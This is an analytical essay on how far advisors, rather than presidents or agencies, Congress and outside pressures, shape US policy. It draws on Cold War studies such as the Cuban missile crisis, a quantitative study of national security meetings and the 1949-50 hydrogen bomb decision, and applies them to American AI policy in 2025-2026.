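The most useful comparison is between successive advisors to the same president. If presidents decide, a new advisor should end up defending the existing policy, but if advisors steer, policy should move toward the new advisor's views. Policy may have moved this way when Eisenhower began listening to different scientists about nuclear testing.

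When policy changes after an advisor is replaced, the reason for the replacement matters. A president who adopts a new position may fire the old advisor and hire someone who agrees with it, so the president causes both the policy change and the staff change. A departure caused by illness, a scandal or a better job offer is a fairer test of an advisor's influence. The president's statements on the issue before the new advisor arrived are also useful evidence.

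Where no such departure exists, researchers can try to separate the two influences statistically. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) found that conflictual choices became more likely as hawks dominated the debate, after accounting for the leader's own disposition. This is evidence against the idea that advisors merely echo the president, though the result depends on measuring the leader's disposition well.

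Trump's two big AI appointments in the autumn of 2026 differ in how much they can show about advisors' influence. He picked Jay Clayton as AI czar, so if policy moves toward Clayton's views, Trump may have wanted it to move anyway. Stephen Miller made his name on immigration, and Trump probably didn't make him chief of staff for his opinions about AI models. A shift toward Miller's views would be better evidence of an advisor's influence, unless the midterm defeat that same week explains it.

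## The view that agencies, Congress and outside events set the course

Other people have often settled much of a decision before it reaches a president or an advisor. Departments have worked out what they can do and what they would resist, Congress has passed some laws and declined to pass others, companies have already invested, or a foreign rival has acted. People who hold the third view think this explains most of US AI policy. Presidents and advisors then argue over what is left, which may be little more than wording and dates.

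### Routines and bargaining in the Cuban missile crisis

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Graham Allison made the best-known case that a government limits its own leaders. Most accounts of foreign policy at the time treated each government as a single person weighing advantages and disadvantages, and Allison offered two alternatives to that model.

In his organizational process model, a government is a collection of large organizations, each with its own practiced routines. Leaders can start a routine, but they can rarely get an organization to do something new at short notice, so the best predictor of what it will do next is what it is doing now.

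Allison applied this to the air strike that President Kennedy rejected. Kennedy and most of his advisors at first wanted a "surgical strike" that would bomb only the missiles. The Air Force wrote the plan, based on its existing contingency plans for attacking Cuba. The plan also covered storage depots, airports and the artillery facing the US naval base at Guantánamo, and it needed as many as 500 sorties. The planners never studied a smaller strike in detail, because they had classed the missiles as "mobile" and assumed that some might move before the bombers arrived. On 21 October an Air Force general told Kennedy that a surgical strike could be no more than 90 percent effective. Kennedy announced a naval blockade the next day. The following week, civilian experts worked out that moving a missile and reassembling it took six days, and the surgical strike became an option again.

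Allison thought Kennedy had turned away from the strike because of a moral objection to a surprise attack and the belief that the Air Force couldn't carry out a surgical one. The moral objection came from advisors, but the belief about the Air Force came from a planning category that nobody in the White House had chosen.

Allison's governmental politics model, usually known as bureaucratic politics, is the bargaining theory that Krasner attacked. In it, officials' bargaining may produce a result that none of them wanted. Allison used the model to explain why Kennedy couldn't ignore the missiles. Krasner thought Kennedy's own values ruled that out, while Allison pointed to a political fight. Republicans had made Cuba their main issue for the 1962 midterm elections, and the administration had responded by repeatedly denying that the Soviets had put offensive weapons there. McGeorge Bundy did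 so again on television on 14 October, the day the plane photographed the missiles. After so many denials, the administration could hardly ignore the missiles once it learned of them.

The model's slogan is "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that an official's job predicts the official's opinions. If that were always true, the replacement test would nearly always show little individual influence, because the next person in the job would want the same things. But Allison also called personality the "hard core" of the mix, so his theory partly supports the view that individual advisors steer policy.

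### What officials defend

Morton Halperin, who had helped shape President Johnson's arms control proposal at the Pentagon, later wrote *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, a book on why officials fight for their agencies. According to the summary from its publisher, Brookings, a decision that looks like a planned attempt to influence another country may be "a shaky compromise between rival elements" of the government.

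Halperin's main idea is that each organization has an "essence", its dominant group's view of what the organization is for. Officials fight hardest for work that belongs to this essence, and they usually believe sincerely that what is good for the agency is good for the country. Allison gave the example of Kennedy's first budget, which raised the Air Force's funding by about 4 percent. The Air Force protested anyway, partly because its share of all military spending had gone down.

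Disputes between agencies over who does a job can also delay action after a decision is made. The committee that approved spy flights ordered one over western Cuba on 4 October 1962, but the successful flight took place ten days later. Part of the delay came from an argument between the CIA and the Air Force over whose pilots should fly. The Air Force won, and its pilots then had to learn to fly the CIA's planes.

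The dispute between Commerce and OSTP over AI in September 2026 seems to support Halperin's view. Commerce already had the office that tests models, so another secretary might well have defended it as hard as Howard Lutnick did. In that case, replacing Lutnick would have changed the tone of the dispute more than its cause.

### How much the models explain

*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) argues that Allison's book deserved its fame but that his models are too loosely specified to test. Bendor and Hammond sort possible models into twelve kinds by four assumptions: how many people decide, whether they share goals, whether they are perfectly rational, and how much they know. Allison's organizational process and bargaining models each fit more than one of the twelve kinds, and both could fit the same one. A researcher who finds evidence for organizational process therefore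 can't be sure it isn't evidence for bargaining.

They also deny that simple routines must produce predictable behavior. Suppose an agency's level of activity, on a scale from 0 to 1, depends only on last year's level, x, by the rule

next year's level = 3.7 × x × (1 − x)

Starting from 0.4, the next six values are about 0.89, 0.37, 0.86, 0.44, 0.91 and 0.29. The agency follows its rule exactly but looks erratic from outside. Bendor and Hammond meant that the fact that agencies follow routines doesn't by itself imply that they will keep doing what they did last year. They weren't claiming that any agency uses this rule.

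Agencies add to a president's options as well as restricting them, because organizations can do things that no individual could. The Navy had several teams work independently on a key part of its Polaris missile. If four such teams each have a 40 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 percent. Kennedy could not have chosen a blockade without the Navy's routines.

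Bendor and Hammond's objection to the bargaining model is the most damaging to the third view. They ask why a president would bargain with appointees he can dismiss. One possible reason, which Malis also gives, is what appointees know, and another is that they may have allies in Congress. Neither advantage seems to have forced Kennedy to accept a policy he opposed. He and his closest associates preferred the blockade, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara began as a relative dove although many of his uniformed subordinates were hawks.

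"Rethinking Allison's Models" calls Graham Allison's bargaining model "an analytical kitchen sink" because it includes so many influences that it is hard to say what would count against it. Allison published a revised edition with Philip Zelikow in 1999, but Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that it left some of the conceptual problems unsolved. The models still help a researcher decide what to look for, such as who wrote the plan and which officials had friends in Congress. But almost any decision can be described as bargaining afterwards, so counting across many decisions is better evidence than another case study.

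### Who writes executive orders

The political scientist Andrew Rudalevige did the counting for his book *By Executive Order*. As Notice & Comment's *The Role of Federal Agencies in Presidential Administration* reports, he took a random sample of 544 of the nearly 5,850 executive orders issued from 1937 through 2004. He then went through the budget office's files on each order to find out where it came from. Benn (2024), in *Unilateral Action Reconsidered*, describes the scoring:

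- 0: departments produced the order
- 1: departments and the president's staff both contributed, but mostly departments
- 2: both contributed, but mostly the president's staff
- 3: the president's staff produced the order

Agencies did most of the work on about 60 percent of executive orders, and nearly all of it on 44 to 49 percent. Rosenblum estimates in *Pluralizing the Executive* that the president's staff alone drove only about 20 percent. The remaining orders, roughly a third, were joint work.

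Agencies also keep some orders from being issued. Rudalevige found 237 drafts that no president issued, and the most common reason, in 37.1 percent of cases, was opposition within the bureaucracy.

Most drafts that survive go through central clearance, in which the budget office circulates the text to every interested agency and tries to settle objections before the president signs. Rudalevige (2020), in *Central Clearance as Presidential Management*, follows an order on children's health that the Environmental Protection Agency first suggested in August 1996. The seventeen agencies and White House offices that became involved all supported protecting children from environmental hazards, but many disliked what the draft would require of them. By April 1997, notes from one meeting described the order as "weakened already". President Clinton then asked for the burden on agencies to be eased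 a bit more, and the staff revised the order again before he signed it, with its goal unchanged but its terms softened.

White House staff can avoid all this if they are determined enough. In February 1981 a small group wrote President Reagan's order giving the budget office power to review regulations. Departments received the draft at about eight on a Friday evening, with comments due on Monday morning, a public holiday. On Tuesday their lawyers came to the White House expecting to negotiate and found that Reagan had already signed the order.

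An agency can also drop an objection because a White House aide wants the policy. In 2002 the Commerce Department thought a proposed order on historic preservation was unnecessary, but it asked the budget office whether White House staff wanted it and was willing to go along if they did.

Benn scored how much freedom 420 of Rudalevige's orders gave the agencies that had to carry them out. She expected orders drafted by agencies to give them more freedom than orders drafted by the White House, but found the reverse. Officials who draft their own instructions may keep them narrow to avoid trouble later. So agencies seem to have influence either way, because they set the details of the orders they draft and have more room to fill in the details of those the White House drafts.

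Rudalevige's figures have three weaknesses as evidence about AI. Many executive orders are routine, and Rosenblum notes that the president's staff more often lead on significant ones, which would include the main AI orders. Department heads also count as advisors in the sense used here, so an order from the Commerce Department may reflect the secretary's personal views as easily as the department's. And the sample ends in 2004. Presidents issued about 86 orders a year over that period, while Trump issued 225 in 2025, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews 2026). Staff producing more than four orders a week may not consult as widely as their predecessors did. Some more recent evidence supports the agency view. The law professor Tara Leigh Grove interviewed officials from four administrations, most recently Trump's first. According to Notice & Comment, she concluded that agencies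 debate most directives among themselves and the president usually gets involved only when there is a final draft to sign.

### What Congress makes easy

Existing statutes do a lot to determine which policy tools a White House uses. Congress gave the Commerce Department broad power over exports in 2018, so export controls were available when the Biden administration wanted to keep advanced chips from China in 2022, and again when Lutnick acted against Anthropic in 2026. Biden's 2023 order based its reporting rules for AI developers on the Defense Production Act of 1950. An advisor who favors export controls mostly has to persuade the Commerce Department, but licensing would mean persuading Congress, because no statute requires companies to get a license before releasing a model.

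Congress can also influence an executive order after the president signs it. *Participatory unilateralism* (Benn, 2025) argues that committees use oversight to shape how agencies carry out orders. In Benn's earlier study of 1,420 orders from 1970 to 2021, those that gave agencies more authority and freedom drew more hearings, whether or not the president's party controlled Congress. Agencies also influence how orders are carried out, and *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* (Kennedy and Rudalevige, 2025) finds that more independent agencies respond less to orders written without their involvement.

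### Pressures from outside government

Rivalry with China rules out some policies before officials seriously consider them. An official who wants to slow American developers has to explain why Chinese developers would slow down too. That became harder on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the leading American ones. Any adviser to Trump that month, however cautious about AI, would have had to explain the same thing.

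Companies also limit the options because they own the models the government wants to examine. Unless a law requires developers to cooperate, officials can test an unreleased model only with its developer's consent, so any testing plan has to be acceptable to developers. The companies' spending on data centers also supports jobs and share prices that presidents care about. The effect of their lobbying is harder to separate from the influence of advisors. Sacks and industry leaders had both objected to the plan for a 90-day review before the White House weakened it in 2026. They wanted much the same thing, and the companies had their own ways of reaching Trump.

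Public opinion probably matters less. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. That much worry makes it risky for a president to openly oppose all oversight, but people who worry about AI in general seldom have a view on which agency should test models or for how long.

State laws prevent any president from leaving AI entirely unregulated. California passed a law in September 2025 requiring large developers to publish their safety plans, and New York adopted its own law that December. An executive order can't repeal these laws. Federal preemption, which overrides or blocks state law, generally requires Congress or the courts, and the Senate rejected one attempt by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Companies that face different rules in different states have a reason to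 ask for a national standard, even if the White House would rather not write one.

Sudden advances in AI mostly affect timing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Biden signed his main AI order eleven months later. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House in the spring of 2026, and Trump's testing order followed in June. After Mythos, an advisor who wanted government testing would have found it easier to get attention, and one who opposed all testing would have had trouble explaining why.

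### What successive administrations have agreed on

If agencies, Congress and outside events set the course of AI policy, it should stay much the same when White House staff change. Several policy positions survived the largest staff change, in January 2025, when a new president from the other party replaced almost all of the senior staff.

| Shared position | Under Biden | Under Trump |
| --- | --- | --- |
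| The United States should lead the world in AI | The 2024 national security memorandum on AI put this first | Orders in 2019 and January 2025 had the same aim |
| Developers don't need a license to release a model | The 2023 order made developers of the largest models report safety tests, without waiting for approval | The June 2026 order set up voluntary testing and did not authorize licensing |
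| A Commerce Department office should test models by agreement with developers | Created the AI Safety Institute in 2023 | Kept the office and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 |
| China should not be able to buy every advanced American chip | Imposed broad export controls in 2022 | Kept some controls but allowed sales of some chips that Biden had barred |
| The government should help companies build data centers faster | A January 2025 order offered federal land | A July 2025 order replaced Biden's and also offered federal land |
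| Agencies should use more AI, with extra checks on risky uses | A 2024 budget office memo required chief AI officers and safeguards | A 2025 memo kept the officers and many of the safeguards |

The agreement on licensing is weaker than it looks, because Commerce's letter in June 2026 took two Anthropic models offline without any licensing law. Most of the other positions are goals or instruments, and their terms often differed greatly. How much continuity an observer finds depends partly on how broadly they describe the policy. The goal of leading the world in AI would probably have survived any election since 2016, but the list of chips that China may buy changed within Trump's first year back.

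### What the constraints leave open

Defenders of the first two views can accept nearly everything above and still object that constraints rule out some options but don't determine which of the rest officials choose. Rivalry with China makes it hard to propose a long pause, but it is compatible with either refusing to sell China chips or selling it enough to keep its developers dependent on American suppliers. Trump's administration has argued for each at different times. After Mythos, it was difficult for officials to do nothing, but they could still have chosen a 30-day or a 90-day review, put the NSA or Commerce in charge, and made it voluntary or backed it with a new law. Those differences may matter more than the shared goal to someone worried about dangerous models.

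Other governments faced the same technology and chose different policies. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts binding duties on the developers of the most capable models. This counts against the idea that advances in AI determine policy. It is weaker evidence that individual advisors do, because Europe also has different institutions and no AI companies as large as the American ones.

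Some constraints are also only as strong as people's belief in them, so an advisor who changes the president's view of what is possible also changes the president's options. Someone has to tell the president that China will catch up within months, or that a 90-day review would drive companies abroad, and that person may be wrong. Johnson may have been wrong that leaving Vietnam would wreck his domestic program, but the belief could have limited him just as much as if it were true.

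A policy that survives a change of staff is only modest evidence that agencies, Congress and outside events set the course. Suppose that AI policy in March 2027 is the same as it was when Stephen Miller replaced Susie Wiles. The change of chief of staff would then have made no visible difference on the questions that came up in those months. Outside pressure might be the cause, but it might also be that Trump had made up his mind, that Miller was busy with immigration, or that agencies were still carrying out an order whose terms Wiles had helped to settle. A different chief of staff with strong opinions about AI might still have changed the policy.

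Continuity is better evidence for this view when the new officials disliked what they inherited and could have ended it. The AI testing office at the Commerce Department nearly meets that standard. Trump revoked the order behind much of Biden's AI policy in his first week, and his advisors had little sympathy for its approach to safety, yet the office survived under a new name. This suggests that developers and security officials found it useful enough to protect, whoever was in charge. Its work did shift toward national security and away from the broader harms that Biden's staff had cared about.

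## Statistical evidence that advisors change what presidents decide

The best statistical evidence on whether advisors change presidents' decisions, or only reflect what the president already wanted, is a 2024 article by Jost and colleagues on American foreign policy from 1947 to 1988. It checks whether the same president chose differently when different people were advising, which a researcher can do with hundreds of decisions. A history of one decision can seldom separate an advisor's influence from the president's own wishes, since it covers only one president and one outcome.

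### What the study measured

Tyler Jost, Joshua Kertzer, Eric Min and Robert Schub collected records of 2,685 meetings under eight presidents, from Truman to Reagan. Of these, 791 were formal National Security Council meetings and 1,894 were informal, some with a single advisor and some with dozens. The team split the records into 104,504 statements and identified the 1,134 people who made them.

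Jost and colleagues then used biographies to estimate how hawkish each official was, meaning how willing to threaten or use force. Researchers often judge this from what an official recommended, which is circular if the aim is to explain the decision that followed. Jost and colleagues instead began with a 1976 survey of American leaders, which had 2,119 responses, and measured each person's hawkishness from 15 questions, such as whether the United States should use force to stop communism from spreading. They trained a statistical model to predict that score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from facts such as age, education, party and military service, and applied it to the officials in the meetings. For senior officials they adjusted the effect of party, because the Democrats were the more hawkish party early in the Cold War.

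In the 1976 figures, being a military officer adds about 0.15 to the score and being a Republican adds 0.09, while being a Democrat and having a PhD each subtract 0.09. A Republican officer therefore scores roughly 0.4 higher than a Democrat of the same age with a PhD.

These scores are rough. Among survey respondents not used to train the model, the correlation between predicted and actual hawkishness was 0.53, and the model rated extreme hawks too low and extreme doves too high. It also gives two people with the same biography the same score, even if their views differ sharply.

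Research assistants searched each record for decisions that the president approved and that could have had visible effects, such as moving forces, raising military spending or opening talks. They left out requests for further study. They found 950 decisions about adversaries and classed 702 as conflictual and 248 as cooperative.

The team also checked whether the meetings involved real discussion. In a sample of meetings, about a third of presidents' statements asked advisors for information or opinions, and 64 percent of the meetings included some disagreement. The hawkishness scores, though rough, predicted what advisors argued for. In another sample, advisors at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 percent more likely to recommend confrontation than those at the 20th.

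### The size of the effect

For each meeting, the team averaged the advisors' scores, giving more weight to those who spoke more. A 0.1 rise in this average was associated with about 35 percent more conflictual decisions (95 percent confidence interval about 12 to 62 percent, from a published coefficient of 2.98). A typical meeting produced 0.26 such decisions, so this is roughly nine extra decisions per hundred meetings.

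Replacing the Democratic professor with the Republican officer in a meeting where four advisors speak equally often would produce a 0.1 rise. That is a big change in one advisor, but such changes happen when one party replaces another.

Jost and colleagues accounted for the president's own views by including the president's score in some models. Other models compare only meetings within the same presidency, so a president's general preference for hawks can't produce the result. Both approaches give nearly the same estimate. They also controlled for the subject of each discussion, in case a president who planned to be tough on a subject invited hawks to discuss it.

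Responsible Statecraft's *Would Trump 2.0 be a hawk or a dove?* reported that the most hawkish group of advisors would make six times as many aggressive choices as the least hawkish. The sixfold figure in the published study comes from a different calculation, which averages everyone who spoke, apparently including the president, and ignores how much each person said. For advisors alone, weighted by how much they spoke, the published increase is a little more than threefold. The advisor figure also changed less before publication. In a July 2023 draft by Jost and colleagues, it was already just over threefold, while the whole-group figure was just under fivefold.

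Both figures compare the most extreme meetings in four decades, and no change of staff is as large as the difference between those meetings. Responsible Statecraft added that the gap could mean hundreds of extra moves over one presidency, but that is hard to reconcile with a sample of only 702 conflictual decisions across eight presidents.

### Whether presidents had picked advisors who agreed

Advisors' hawkishness scores varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them. If the selection effect explained the result, presidents would have had advisors about as hawkish as themselves. Reagan chose a fellow hawk, Caspar Weinberger, as defense secretary, but Obama chose Hillary Clinton, who was more hawkish than he was, as secretary of state.

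The draft also reports a test close to the second question of the replacement test. It compares people appointed to senior national security posts since Truman with those whom presidents considered but did not appoint. The appointees were no closer to the president in hawkishness than the others. This is good evidence that presidents weren't choosing mainly on hawkishness. However, everyone on a shortlist may already be acceptable to the president, and scores based on biography can't show whether a president picked the more agreeable of two lawyers with similar backgrounds.

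As another check, the team scored how hawkish the most senior officials were in each of 501 months, without regard to meetings, and counted the militarized disputes involving the United States that began that month. Months when these officials were more hawkish had more disputes. Presidents can't have produced this result by choosing whom to invite to meetings.

The president's own score did not reliably predict conflictual decisions. This does not show that presidents don't matter, because there were only eight of them and Eisenhower had an outsized effect on the result. He scored as fairly dovish in the model, but he made 329 of the 702 conflictual decisions.

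### Person and post

Officials' views did not simply follow from their jobs, which is evidence against the slogan that where you stand depends on where you sit. Chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff generally score higher than secretaries of state, but Alexander Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, scores higher than Cyrus Vance, who held the post under Carter. When Jost and colleagues rebuilt the scores without officials' current affiliations, the new scores correlated 0.95 with the old ones. The main result mostly held but was weaker.

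When advisors' hawkishness was held constant, each additional Defense Department official in a meeting was associated with about 14 percent more conflictual decisions, and each additional intelligence official with about 38 percent more. This may be partly because presidents call in intelligence officials when something threatening has happened. Even so, agencies seem to have had some effect on decisions beyond the opinions of the officials they sent.

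### Where the effect weakens

The article's appendix has many versions of the main test, and some give much weaker evidence of advisors' influence than the headline result. The table converts the coefficients into the percentage change in conflictual decisions associated with a 0.1 rise in advisors' average score. Every row controls for the president's score.

| Version of the test | Change in conflictual decisions | Statistically significant? |
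| --- | --- | --- |
| All meetings | +35% | Yes |
| Formal National Security Council meetings | +60% | Yes |
| Informal meetings | −3% | No |
| Meetings outside crises | +62% | Yes |
| Meetings during crises | +6% | Unclear |
| Leaving out decisions about the Soviet Union | +26% | No |
| Scores that ignore current affiliation | +22% | Yes |

The Soviet row is not very worrying. The estimate is still fairly large, and it may have lost statistical significance because removing those decisions leaves only 356 of the 950.

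The results for informal meetings are a bigger problem for the view that advisors steer policy. Presidents choose who attends these meetings, whereas the law largely determines who attends the National Security Council. As Krasner would have expected, advisors' scores had no detectable effect in informal meetings once the team added its controls, while the president's own hawkishness predicted the balance between conflictual and cooperative decisions.

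Jost and colleagues treat the crisis result as only weak evidence that advisors matter less in a crisis, partly because it doesn't appear in every model. But in the models that count conflictual decisions, most of the advisors' effect disappears during crises, which may mean that advisors matter most when the president has time to listen to them.

### Presidents' experience and group bias

Saunders compared the two Iraq wars and argues that advisors can more easily steer a president who knows too little to check their work. She also argues that officials take a delegated task more seriously, and gather better information for it, when they know the president could judge the result. In her account, experienced presidents are also better at getting varied advice, while inexperienced ones tend to prefer plans that sound certain. She concludes that an experienced team can't make up for an inexperienced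 president.

Pfiffner (2018), in *President Bush and the Invasion of Iraq*, puts more weight on George W. Bush's temperament. Bush disdained orderly procedure and never held a National Security Council meeting to weigh the arguments for and against going to war. If Pfiffner is right, the poor planning for postwar Iraq came partly from the way Bush preferred to make decisions, and more knowledge might not have improved the planning.

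Jost and colleagues tested one implication of Saunders's argument by comparing each president's years of foreign policy experience with the average for the advisors in the meeting. Hawkish advisors were about as able to push decisions toward conflict under experienced presidents as under inexperienced ones. This gives less reason to expect that a president who knows the subject will be hard to sway. It doesn't refute Saunders, who was mainly explaining the quality of decisions, while Jost and colleagues measured only their direction. An experienced president might follow a hawk just as often but insist on a better plan.

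Experiments let researchers assign people to groups at random. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer et al., 2022) reports three large experiments on mental habits that make conflict more likely, such as assuming that an opponent meant to do harm, or gambling to avoid a certain loss. Groups showed these biases as strongly as individuals did. Having a leader rather than deciding as equals made no significant difference, and diverse groups did about as badly as groups of similar people.

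These experiments tested errors that most people share, and replacing one person with another won't remove an error they both make. The results therefore don't show that a group's composition is unimportant. Hawkishness differs from person to person, but in both the experiments and the meeting records, members' tendencies carried through to the group's choice instead of cancelling out. An AI safety advocate should probably expect a new advisor to change which policy the White House prefers, but not to correct overconfidence that everyone in the room shares.

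### Which way the limits push the estimate

Presidents did not choose their advisors at random, so foreign threats may have inflated the estimate by creating the kind of spurious correlation Malis warned about. Controlling for recent disputes removes only part of this problem. Errors in the hawkishness scores probably shrink the estimate, because they obscure any real relationship.

Relying on recorded meetings mostly makes the estimate too low. Many of the missing National Security Council records are from the presidencies of Carter and Reagan, who had little foreign policy experience and probably delegated more. Meeting records also don't show when an advisor kept a question from coming up or an official undermined a decision afterwards. When Trump ordered troops out of Syria in 2019, his envoy Jim Jeffrey persuaded him to leave a small force. According to Responsible Statecraft, Jeffrey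 later said "we were always playing shell games" with US leaders about troop numbers. But unrecorded conversations may resemble the informal meetings, where advisors' hawkishness had no clear effect. So the study probably understates advisors' total influence but may overstate how often they win an argument in person.

The estimate is probably too high for recent presidents because it is based on Cold War decisions. Eisenhower, who used the National Security Council very formally, accounts for 44 percent of those decisions, and the effect is strongest in formal meetings. It should be smaller in a White House that works by phone calls and drop-in visits.

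Because the study covers the use of force rather than technology, it probably understates how far an advisor can move a president on AI and overstates how much that changes policy. Presidents expect to decide about war and arrive with opinions on it, so advisors should find it easier to sway them on a technical subject. But a president can order a blockade directly, whereas much of AI policy also needs companies, agencies or Congress to cooperate. It is also unclear who would count as a hawk on AI. An official can favor strict export controls on China and oppose any testing of American models, so a single scale wouldn't capture both positions.

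### What to expect on AI

*Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* (Clark, Dolan and Jost 2025) sorts the research on officials' influence by how centralized decision-making is and by the criteria leaders use to select officials. If the president decides with a few aides, those aides should have a lot of influence and experts in the departments should have little. Advisors picked for their views on a subject should rarely pull policy away from what the president would have done anyway, but those picked for loyalty or prominence may, because the president didn't choose them for their views.

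By the autumn of 2026, AI policy was fairly centralized under a task force that reported to the president and the chief of staff, although the Commerce Department could still act in its own name. Advisors seem to have been chosen mostly for reasons other than AI. Jost told Responsible Statecraft that presidents also consider which parts of their base an appointment will please, and in Trump's case loyalty appears to be another main criterion. This combination suggests that a few people near Trump are likely to have a large effect on AI policy, and that the policy is likely to shift noticeably when one of them leaves. They probably influence Trump by persuading him privately, since loyal advisors seldom publicly threaten to resign.

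Centralization can change during a presidency. Tallo's dissertation on American presidents and Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan describes how Erdoğan centralized foreign policy institutions as his power grew, while George H. W. Bush trusted and included the departments. Malis and Thrall (2025), in *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation*, argue that officials have more freedom when domestic politics occupies their leaders, because supervising them takes time the leaders need elsewhere. If this is also true of AI, officials had the most freedom when few voters cared about the subject and should have less now that Trump hears about it constantly.

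These predictions come from research on diplomacy and war, and they could easily be wrong. It would be evidence against them if AI policy stayed the same through several changes among Trump's closest aides while he was busy with something else.

### The data that would settle it

Repeating the Cold War study for AI wouldn't work yet, even if every record were open. If researchers found a tenth as many AI decisions as the study has foreign policy decisions, which seems generous for the years since 2022, the confidence interval would be about three times as wide. The study's interval runs from 12 to 62 percent more decisions in the advisors' preferred direction. The AI interval would run from about a quarter fewer to well over twice as many, which would be compatible with all three views.

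A small amount of good evidence would help more than a large amount of weak evidence. Researchers would need to score each advisor's views from before they took the job, using speeches, articles and investments, with separate scores for regulating developers and for restricting exports. They would need the same scores for the runners-up for the job, and successive drafts of each order showing who asked for changes. The most valuable evidence would be a record of what the president said about the question before hearing any advice, but that is also the least likely to exist.

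Most of the drafts will stay closed for years, Biden's until at least January 2030 and those from Trump's current term until at least 2034. Researchers could start on the scores now by surveying people who work on AI policy, as others surveyed foreign policy leaders in 1976. They could also ask former officials, while they still remember, which other candidates the White House considered for each post.

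## Nuclear decisions from the hydrogen bomb to missile defence

The replacement test is easier to apply to Cold War nuclear decisions than to recent AI policy, because far more of the records are public. Three cases suit it well: Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, Eisenhower's to suspend nuclear tests and Reagan's to seek a defense against missiles.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

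On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. American physicists had discussed since 1942 whether such a bomb could set off a much larger explosion in hydrogen, but nobody knew how to build that weapon, which they called the "Super". Twelve days after Truman's announcement, Lewis Strauss proposed an intensive effort to develop it. Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons program.

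McGeorge Bundy, a former national security advisor, described Strauss's campaign in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. By mid-October Strauss had the support of the physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, and of Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's joint committee on atomic energy. Strauss was also an old friend of Sidney Souers, Truman's senior aide on national security, and Truman encouraged Strauss through Souers to press for an early decision.

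The General Advisory Committee (1949), the commission's scientific advisors, took up the proposal at the end of October. Its chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, and the commission had almost always accepted its technical judgments. The eight members present thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of them supported a crash program. Six, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it. They called it a possible "weapon of genocide" and argued that atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviets used one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

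One of the six, Lee DuBridge, also doubted that the Super offered much advantage over atomic bombs. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989), he estimated that thirty atomic bombs could do the same job as one Super against any realistic target. Each Super would use enough material and reactor time to make eight atomic bombs. That implied an advantage of a little under four to one, but after allowing for extra time and effort he put it at only two or three to one.

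David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Truman on 9 November 1949 that the commissioners had split three to two over developing the hydrogen bomb (Lilienthal, 1949, *Memorandum for the President by the United States Atomic Energy Commission*). He and two colleagues opposed it. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about controlling such weapons, and to go ahead if that failed and the military agreed.

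Truman gave the question to a committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. Johnson and Lilienthal got on so badly at the first meeting that Acheson shuttled between them instead. Supporters of the weapon wrote to Truman directly. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) asked him to give the weapon the highest priority, and McMahon sent him a 5,000-word brief. McMahon also warned that a Democrat on his own committee might attack Truman on the floor of Congress if the president refused.

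The opponents did much less. Truman had forbidden officials and advising scientists to discuss the subject publicly, and the scientists obeyed. Oppenheimer had planned to appeal to the president but gave up after failing to convince Acheson, who couldn't see how setting an example would persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm.

In mid-January the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets to have the weapon if the United States did not. By 19 January Truman had told Acheson that their argument made sense. The committee held its second meeting on 31 January and took its recommendation to Truman the same day, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. Lilienthal had signed reluctantly, and Truman cut him short as he explained his doubts. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said there was no choice.

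*The H-Bomb Decision: How to Decide Without Actually Choosing* (Schilling, 1961) argues that the process produced a minimal decision, which closed off as few options as possible and gave each side something. In public, Truman told the commission only "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons" (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). His private instructions left the scale and pace of the program to the commission and the Pentagon, according to Foster's *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. Lilienthal had hoped that a general review of strategy would come first, but it ran alongside the work on the bomb.

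Schilling's description fits Truman's decision in January, when he avoided the choice about production, better than his decision in March. Acheson had wanted to say explicitly that Truman would decide about production later, but he dropped the paragraph when Johnson objected. On 1 February, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviets. On 10 March, 38 days after the January decision, he secretly approved preparations to produce the weapon, before anyone knew whether it would work.

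### Whether other advisors could have stopped it

Truman could easily have had different advice. His naval aide, Admiral Robert Dennison, had proposed the committee of three and suggested that it consult people such as Oppenheimer, Conant and George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, all of whom opposed the Super. The departments instead supplied staff who kept to their agencies' agendas.

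Bundy thought a better process might have turned the Fermi and Rabi proposal into a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could have been sure of having the weapon without a test, and the other could have detected that test from outside, so a ban wouldn't have needed inspectors on Soviet territory. Bundy slightly overstated the case when he wrote that nobody put such an option to Truman, because the commission's memorandum did mention in one sentence that two scientists favored a conditional pledge, and their report was attached. But no one developed the idea into a policy Truman could have adopted.

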